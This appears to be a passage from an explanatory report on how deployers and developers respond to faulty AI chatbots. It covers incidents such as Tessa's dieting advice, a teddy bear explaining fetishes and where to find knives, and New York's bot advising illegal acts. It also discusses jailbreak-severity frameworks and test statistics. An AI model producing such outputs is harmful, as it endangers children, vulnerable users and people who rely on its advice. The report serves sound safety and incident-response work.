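Cass controlled whether Tessa could return to prewritten replies, and those replies may have had faults too. In October 2022, Tessa had told the head of another eating-disorder charity to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said this was prewritten text, but one of Tessa's designers denied that her team had written it.

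NEDA also had little to replace Tessa with. That same month, the charity had closed its human helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, as WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports. Visitors could still use a screening tool and a map of other resources, but neither offered conversation.

The British parcel firm DPD had an easier time in January 2024, when a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, got its chatbot to swear and to call DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. Gregory (2024) reports in *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* that DPD blamed an error after a system update and said it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. Its human customer service carried on. DPD said the AI part had worked for years, so the lapse was more probably in how it checked the update than in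 how it launched the chatbot. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) instead attributes the embarrassment to launching a chatbot without adequate oversight.

New York City launched a chatbot on Microsoft's cloud platform in autumn 2023 to explain local rules to business owners. The following March, reporters found that it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city still had the bot online about a week later. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. Meanwhile, the city labelled it "a beta product" and told users to check its answers against the links provided and not to treat them as legal advice, according to THE CITY (2024).

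Later the city improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would accept, but an audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) concluded that the bot still appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down. The bot's page now has a notice that the test has ended and sends visitors to the city's main website.

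| | Tessa | DPD | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Dieting advice to people with eating disorders | Swearing and insults about the firm | Advice to break the law |
| What the deployer switched off | The whole chatbot | The AI part of the chat | Nothing at first, then the whole chatbot |
| When | Within a day of seeing the screenshots | Immediately, by its own account | About 22 months after the first report |
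| What users had left | A screening tool and a map of resources | Human staff | The city's website |

DPD had the least harmful fault and the best substitute. New York's decision to keep its bot online is the hardest to defend, because the city's website already offered a substitute. A café owner who used the bot had to check every answer there or risk breaking the law, and could have started there instead. Adams could argue that a public test reveals errors officials would never think of, but the city's own staff could have put the public's questions to the bot without any café owner acting on the answers.

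### How OpenAI cut off a toymaker

A supplier can also cut off a deployer by closing its account. OpenAI did this in November 2025 to FoloToy, a Singapore company that sells a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. Researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had tested the bear as a child might use it. When Kumma ran on GPT-4o, it explained sexual fetishes in detail after some simple prompting, and once asked which would be the most fun to explore. When it ran on a model from the French developer Mistral, it told the researchers where to find knives and pills and how to light a match.

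OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules on protecting under-18s, and FoloToy paused sales and announced a safety audit. The pause could protect only children who did not yet have one of the company's AI teddy bears. The suspension could affect bears that children already had, but only those using OpenAI's models, so it did not address the advice on knives and matches. It also did not stop FoloToy from switching to another supplier. AFP reported, in a story carried by eNCA as *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, that the bear was on sale and running on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

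FoloToy resumed sales after what it called a full week of review. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that, around the same time, two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 appeared among the models Kumma's owners could choose. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had formally restored access.

FoloToy said that it had strengthened its safeguards and delivered new safety rules through its cloud system. This is a sensible approach because the rules can reach bears already sold without parents having to do anything. But Landymore suspects that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o. If so, an owner who chose a different model in the menu could lose much of it. FoloToy would have to test every model on the menu, and a week is a short time to do that.

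### An emergency switch to another supplier

The pharmacy may want a different supplier if the fault is in the model, earlier snapshots share it, and the supplier has no remedy ready. It may also want one if the model becomes unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did. It should first send dose questions to its pharmacists so that it doesn't have to rush the switch.

Before starting any engineering work, the pharmacy has to check the new supplier's data terms. Customers tell the chatbot about their illnesses, so the pharmacy has to know where the supplier stores messages, how long it keeps them and whether it trains on them. Such checks can rule out many candidates. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Many models failed Verint's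 internal review of bias, privacy, licences and hosting costs before anyone tested their answers. A legal review of this kind takes longer than an evening, so the pharmacy needs to have approved a second supplier before an emergency.

Next, an engineer changes the model's name in the software, along with any settings that the new model doesn't accept. For instance, some models reject the old setting for maximum reply length. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied changes that programmers made to public code after suppliers had retired a model. In 94% of cases they had to edit the program itself, because they had written the model's name into it. About 8% of the genuine replacements involved a silent failure, in which the software hid the error from users, as when a program for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

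The format of the replies may change too. The pharmacy's software might need the drug, the dose and the warning in separate labelled fields so that it can show the warning in red. If the new model puts a friendly sentence first, the software may fail to find the warning. Verint dropped two of OpenAI's open-weight models because they could not reliably follow its format. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from China, had similar trouble until Verint added correctly formatted examples to the prompt.

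It is harder to say how much of the prompt to rewrite. Tursio had to rewrite its prompts, but Verint's old prompt worked surprisingly well on other models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned a prompt for each of 11 models and then tested each prompt on the other models. Accuracy was 1.4% lower on average than with each model's ordinary prompt.

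Some of the trouble comes from behavior the old prompt never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that large drops after a model update were almost twice as common for unwritten requirements as for written ones. Between two versions of GPT-4o released three months apart, replies became 14% less likely to mention customer support when the prompt didn't ask for it. If the pharmacy's old model had always added the pharmacist's number without being told to, nobody might notice until the new one stopped. I expect the quickest approach is to keep the old prompt, add explicit rules for this kind of behavior, and rewrite only what fails a test.

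When the pharmacy switches suppliers, it loses the old supplier's filters but can keep its own filter if that runs on the pharmacy's servers. The new supplier's filters may be stricter and block a parent's question about paracetamol for a baby, or looser and let through questions about poisoning someone. The pharmacy should test both kinds of question before it reopens the chat.

The business must also decide what to do with conversations already under way. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write every reply except the last, which a second model wrote. The second model's success at following instructions ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 13 points higher than when it wrote the whole conversation. In a reading test, models sometimes stuck to the other model's earlier answers even though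 the passage was still available to them. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through the new model before a switch. If the old model was giving wrong doses, the pharmacy would do better to start every conversation afresh.

### Retesting one question at a time

A new model can do better on average and still fail on questions that the old one answered correctly. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured this for three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 test questions, 50 times each, because a single changed answer may be due to chance. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test.

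| Change of model | Test | Change in average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

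The last row shows why output formats are worth checking separately. When Xu and Wu rescored the same replies ignoring small formatting differences, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. Such differences could cause a program looking for a labelled field to fail, even if a customer reading the reply might notice nothing wrong.

Xu and Wu left out tests on which the models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so answers to easy questions would probably change less often. They also studied updates from only one supplier. Changing suppliers may well alter more, but their figures don't cover it.

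Published scores for the new model won't replace the pharmacy's own tests, because the effect of switching models depends on the prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked models to judge how relevant a passage was to a search. With one prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human judges from 55.8% to 35.6%. With another prompt on the same data, the same move raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%.

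When the pharmacy tests the new model on its questions about doses, it should run each question several times and look at every one where the answers got worse. A model that improves overall but gets children's doses wrong should not answer questions about children. Pharmacists need to read the riskiest answers themselves. Verint used a language model to grade answers, and on questions from Verint's own field, even the best grading method accepted an estimated 37.5% of the answers that people had judged wrong. The estimate comes from a small sample, but that error rate is far too high for checking answers about medicines.

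### Notice periods and sudden suspension

Suppliers promise some warning before they retire a model. Kim summarises the policies of three of them:

| Supplier | Notice of a planned retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
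| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for generally available Gemini models, and at least two weeks for previews |

Every request to a pinned snapshot fails from its shutdown date. Kim estimates that programmers made 82% of their replacements after that date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, but 13% for an OpenAI service shut down with a year's notice. Longer notice probably helps, although that service also took more work to replace, which may have made people plan ahead. Not all the late replacements mean that a product had broken. Reviewers classed 40% of them as repairs to a working product, and many of the rest as planned changes or tidying up.

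A business that builds on a preview model takes a larger risk. Tursio had a year's notice of GPT-4-32k's retirement, then moved to GPT-4.5-preview and got three months' notice.

These periods cover planned retirement and give no protection in an emergency. Fable 5's customers lost the model on the evening of the government's order, and OpenAI cut FoloToy off for breaking its rules. A deployer should therefore check its contract for a separate suspension clause. It needs to know what allows the supplier to suspend access, whether a fault in one product can close the whole account, and how to regain access. If it buys the model through a cloud company, it should check these points with both that company and the model's developer.

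The supplier must be able to act without warning when a toy is describing fetishes to children, but a deployer can still reasonably ask for written reasons and for a suspension limited to the product at fault. Given the Tessa case, a deployer might also want a clause requiring its consent before the supplier adds a feature that generates its own replies.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

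Customers usually deal with the deployer and may never learn who supplied the model. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within days, but the airline refused.

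In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission." It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

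The ruling comes only from a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province, and a language model may not have been involved, because the airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it had used. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. It did not make businesses liable for every mistake, so a business that had tested its chatbot properly might have a better defence. A business that had left a chatbot online for months with a known fault would probably find it harder to claim reasonable care.

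A warning next to the chat window might help a deployer, since it makes relying on the answer less reasonable. But New York told users to double-check every answer, which is much like what the tribunal thought Air Canada's customers should not have to do. The Markup (2024) reported that the city's commissioner for small businesses had said of the Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government." An American court would not have to follow the Canadian decision, and it might treat a city differently from an airline.

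If the supplier's model caused the mistake, the deployer may be able to recover its costs from the supplier, depending on their contract, but the customer can't be expected to wait for that. Correcting the chatbot also doesn't help someone who has already acted on its answer. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update it, but Moffatt still had to go to the tribunal for the money. A pharmacy that blocks its chatbot from answering dose questions still has to find and telephone the customers who have already received a wrong answer.

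## How should a responder choose a measure and check that it held?

A pharmacy whose chatbot starts quoting wrong doses can change the prompt, filter dose questions, switch to an earlier version of the model, hide the chat window, or combine several of these. The table compares the main measures on six properties. The entries are judgements based on the incidents described so far, not measurements, and they may not hold for every product.

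| Measure | Speed | Coverage | Precision | Reversibility | Disruption | Typical new failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Minutes to hours | Partial, and only where products share the prompt | Low to medium | High | Usually low | Curt or evasive answers |
| Filter | Minutes for keywords, longer for a classifier | Good for known requests, weaker for new wording | Low for keywords, medium for a classifier | High | Low on average, high in a few fields | Blocked harmless requests |
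| Rollback | About a day for a large service | High if an update caused the fault | High | Medium | Low to medium | Old faults return |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Nearly complete for a hosted model | Very low | High, unless the developer destroys the weights | Very high | Broken products, hurried replacements |
| Switching off a feature | Minutes with a server flag, weeks without | High if the feature is separate | Medium | High | Low, or severe if users are attached to it | People type the same request |
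| Access for selected users only | Minutes, if the company has already vetted them | Low if the only test is payment | Medium | High | Medium | Leaked identity documents |
| Rate limit | Minutes | Low if one reply can do serious harm | Low | High | Medium for heavy users | Extra accounts, lost context |
| Account ban | Minutes, once someone finds the account | Low | High with careful review | Medium | Severe for people banned by mistake | Return on a new account |
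| National block | Hours to days | One country, with leaks through VPNs | Very low | High | High in that country | More use of VPNs |

Withdrawal is fast and thorough, but it disrupts harmless users the most. Rollback can be almost as thorough with much less disruption, but only if an update caused the fault, so a responder who doesn't know the cause shouldn't rely on rollback alone.

### Adding a prompt change to a rollback

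Suppose a chatbot starts giving 1,000 harmful replies an hour. Its developer can change the system prompt after one hour, which would stop 70% of them. Restoring the previous version of the model would stop all of them but take 24 hours.

With the rollback alone, the model gives 24,000 harmful replies over 48 hours, all in the first day. With the prompt change alone, it gives 15,100 (1,000 in the first hour and 300 in each of the other 47). If the developer does both, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the model gives 7,900 (1,000 in the first hour and 300 in each of the next 23).

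The prompt change does better than the rollback here partly because the comparison stops at 48 hours. With the prompt change, 300 harmful replies an hour still get through, so after about 78 hours the total would be higher than with the rollback. The result also assumes that everyone gets the old model at the end of the 24 hours. If users moved to it steadily over the day, the rollback alone would let through about 12,000 harmful replies, fewer than the prompt change within 48 hours. Doing both would still let through the fewest, about 4,300.

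These totals leave out the harm each measure does to harmless users. To include it, the developer has to decide how much disruption is as bad as one harmful reply. Suppose it decides that ten spoiled answers to harmless questions are as bad as one harmful reply. If the new prompt spoils 2,000 such answers an hour, it does as much harm each hour as 200 harmful replies. Suppose also that the rollback breaks some customers' software, and that the developer considers this as bad as 3,000 harmful replies in total.

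The next table gives total harm over 48 hours, counted in harmful replies. The rollback again takes effect at the end of the first day. In the third column, the rollback's disruption rises from 3,000 to 15,000. In the last column, the disruption is 3,000 again, but a crude prompt spoils 8,000 harmless answers an hour.

| Measures | Moderate disruption | Costly rollback | Crude prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
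| Rollback alone | 27,000 | 39,000 | 27,000 |
| Prompt change alone | 24,500 | 24,500 | 52,700 |
| Both | 15,500 | 27,500 | 29,300 |

The prompt change is worth adding to a rollback only if it does less harm than the 700 harmful replies an hour it prevents. The crude prompt does as much harm as 800 such replies an hour, so the developer would do better to leave it out and wait for the rollback.

With the more careful prompt, 300 harmful replies an hour still get through, and spoiled answers do as much damage as another 200. A rollback on the second day would prevent both, the equivalent of 500 harmful replies an hour or 12,000 over the day. If the rollback itself does damage equivalent to 15,000 harmful replies, it isn't worthwhile over the first 48 hours. It becomes worthwhile if the developer needs more than 54 hours to prepare a full fix. A responder therefore needs an estimate of the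 repair time before ruling out a disruptive measure.

The developer could also take the chatbot offline after the first hour until the old version is ready. That would be better than the careful prompt if an hour without the chatbot did less harm than 500 harmful replies. If the harmful replies are insults, the hour offline might well do more harm than they would. If each harmful reply could kill someone, ten spoiled answers would no longer be nearly as bad as one harmful reply, and the developer should take the chatbot offline.

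### Rating a safeguard bypass

Harm is harder to estimate when nobody has yet misused a reported way round a safeguard. Anthropic proposed four criteria for such cases in June 2026, after the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5: capability gain beyond existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

In July Anthropic turned the criteria into a draft scale for computer security, with levels from 0 to 4. It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar framework that scores each criterion from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

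| Criterion | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Top score for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Three if the attacker gets about as much as from a model without safeguards |
| Breadth | Zero if it works on a single vulnerability | Three if it works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
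| Ease of weaponisation | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | Three if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Discoverability | Full score if the technique is public; zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Three if anyone can look it up; zero if it needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment |

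Both frameworks add up the scores but give capability gain a special role. In Anthropic's draft, a bypass with no capability gain is rated level 0, however easy it is to find. In the Forum's version, capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can go. The Forum says that companies should still deal with bypasses that score zero, using their ordinary policies and security ratings.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a bypass had let a model find it just before then, the gain would have been large, because no other tool could find it. The same bypass would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

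Anthropic's staff can raise the level the sum produces but can't lower it. They might raise it if the bypass had already revealed a critical flaw in common software, or if nobody could block the technique soon. For the most severe class, such as a bypass that attackers are using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

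The main objection is that developers grade bypasses of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support Anthropic's scale but point out that a developer has reason to understate severity, since it likes to advertise that its model withstood outside testing. The rule against lowering a level offers little protection if the first score is too low. A developer also chooses which tools to compare the bypass with. On Anthropic's tests, the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal might have scored zero for capability gain, which would have put it at level 0. That score may be right, but Anthropic ran the tests and had the most to gain from the result.

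Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their scoring rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and warn every affected developer. Developers also need to read reports before they can score them. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent xAI evidence of a bypass that produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

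Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against relying on a severity score without considering where the model is used. Security teams have often misused CVSS, the standard score for the severity of software flaws, by repairing flaws in order of score without asking whether attackers could reach them. A bypass matters much less in a shop's customer-service chatbot than in a model that controls a company's servers, yet the four criteria would give it the same score in both. The article also argues that the scale should belong to a body such as OWASP, a security organisation that is developing its own scoring system, rather than to the companies under assessment. Its writer is a founding member of the OWASP project, but the point about ownership is fair. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Anthropic's proposals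 as a bid to write rules for the whole industry. The Forum's version divides ownership among several developers but gives no share to anyone independent.

A total can also hide differences that affect which measure a responder should choose. A bypass that greatly helps a few experts could have a similar total to one that slightly helps thousands of novices. The first might call for banning a few accounts or adding a narrow filter, and the second for a measure that affects everyone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting such quantities separately, which a responder can do by keeping the four scores beside the total. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its framework before then. Neither framework would help the pharmacy with its wrong doses, because customers get those without using a bypass.

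### Automatic and manual triggers

A company can decide in advance what should trigger a measure. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers where a fault can spread faster than people can react, and manual ones where the decision needs careful thought or the monitoring has missed something. If software raises too many false alarms, staff may start to ignore them, or the company may withdraw a model unnecessarily. The researchers therefore suggest a low threshold for gentle measures, such as an output filter, and a high one for a shutdown.

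An automatic trigger is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on. In one invented scenario, a model starts giving unrelated answers to about 15% of requests at one in the morning. The company's software suspends access for most customers once 3% of replies count as unsatisfactory. But only about a tenth of the bad replies reach a person who can mark them, because the rest go to other software. If the 3% refers to all replies, users could at first mark no more than 1.5% of them. The trigger would not fire until the fault affected 30% of requests, about an hour later, and then only if everyone who saw a bad reply marked it.

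The scenario exempts a few essential customers from the automatic suspension, and they still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. Exempting safety-critical customers makes sense when other people are misusing a model that works properly. When the model itself is faulty, an exemption exposes the customers whom errors would harm most, so an agreed fallback is usually safer. For example, a hospital whose chatbot invents doses is better served by a pharmacist on the telephone than by continued access to the chatbot.

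By five in the morning, the security team has concluded from the replies that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues compare this kind of shared authority with the cord that any Toyota production worker could pull to stop the line. Amazon similarly lets customer-service agents withdraw a product after reports of defects. Giving more people this power makes mistaken shutdowns more likely, but a service can usually recover from those quickly.

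A written plan also matters because a company has commercial reasons to delay. It would lose income and might lose customers to rivals. O'Brien and colleagues also mention that open models may soon catch up, which could make a withdrawal look pointless. Even before an emergency, a company that fears these losses may build poor tools for restricting its model or set the threshold for using them too high. When it estimates the harm of disruption, it may also be tempted to count its own lost revenue as harm to users.

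The researchers suggest agreeing on refunds or service credits with customers in advance, so that nobody has to argue about the cost during the emergency. Developers could also pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The pool would need rules to stop a careless developer from leaving the others to pay for withdrawing its models.

Reporting duties can put outside pressure on a developer. METR (2025), an organisation that tests advanced models, wrote a sample developer policy based mainly on the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. One version of the sample includes reports of serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on severity, and independent assessments both before and after a model's release. The sample may not match the code in every detail, but a developer that expects such a deadline should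 start a record in the first hour, noting when it learned of the fault, what it changed and when. It will also need that record to work out whether a measure helped.

### Replaying the failures

A responder can start checking a measure by resending the requests that caused the harmful replies. Each request should be sent more than once, because a model may answer it differently each time. If a request produced a wrong dose one time in ten before the change, ten repeats would produce no wrong doses about 35% of the time even if the change had done nothing. Thirty repeats would reduce that to about 4%. The responder should therefore run the same requests on the faulty version too, if this can be done away from customers, to find out how often each one failed.

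An engineer who writes a prompt change while looking at the failed requests may fix only those requests. It helps to test the change on some failed requests the engineer hasn't seen and on others that a colleague has reworded. Testers should also replay whole conversations. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

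Testers need to check each way of reaching the model separately, since the website, the app and the API may use different prompts and filters. When X restricted Grok's pictures of real people in January 2026, a test that only tagged Grok in posts would have missed that the edit button still worked. Testers also need to send harmless requests, to find filter errors that block ordinary questions.

### What 300 clean tests can prove

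Suppose testers send 300 different requests of the kind that used to fail, and every reply is fine. If the chatbot still failed on 1% of such requests, the chance of 300 good replies in a row would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but a rate just under that could still produce nearly 10,000 harmful replies in a million similar requests.

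If no test fails, testers can estimate the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence by dividing three by the number of tests. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If they split 300 such tests across four surfaces, each surface gets 75, so a failure rate of about 4% remains plausible on any one surface.

The arithmetic holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the requests users will send. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 300 independent ones. An attacker also won't choose requests at random, and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends plotting successes against the number of attempts, so that a low success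 rate for one attempt isn't mistaken for protection against a persistent user.

A clean result is stronger evidence if the same tests have found faults in other models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It looked for universal bypasses, which each work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. It found 448 in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tests exposed weak safeguards in the first two models, the clean results for the other two are good evidence that they resist basic attacks. FAR.AI didn't call them secure. It estimated that finding a universal bypass in either would cost more than $14,200, compared with about $58 for Grok.

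Tests with harmless requests have the same limits. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests has about a 22% chance of blocking none in a test of 300, yet it would block about 5,000 in every million. Testers can find such errors faster by choosing harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones. One example is a question about the right dose of paracetamol for a baby.

Even after 300 clean tests, the failure rate of the pharmacy's chatbot could be just under 1%. If it answers 2,000 dose questions a day, that would mean nearly 20 wrong doses a day, so the pharmacy shouldn't reopen dose questions to everyone yet. It could have pharmacists check the chatbot's draft answers before customers see them, which would protect customers while the pharmacy collected several thousand more tests from real questions.
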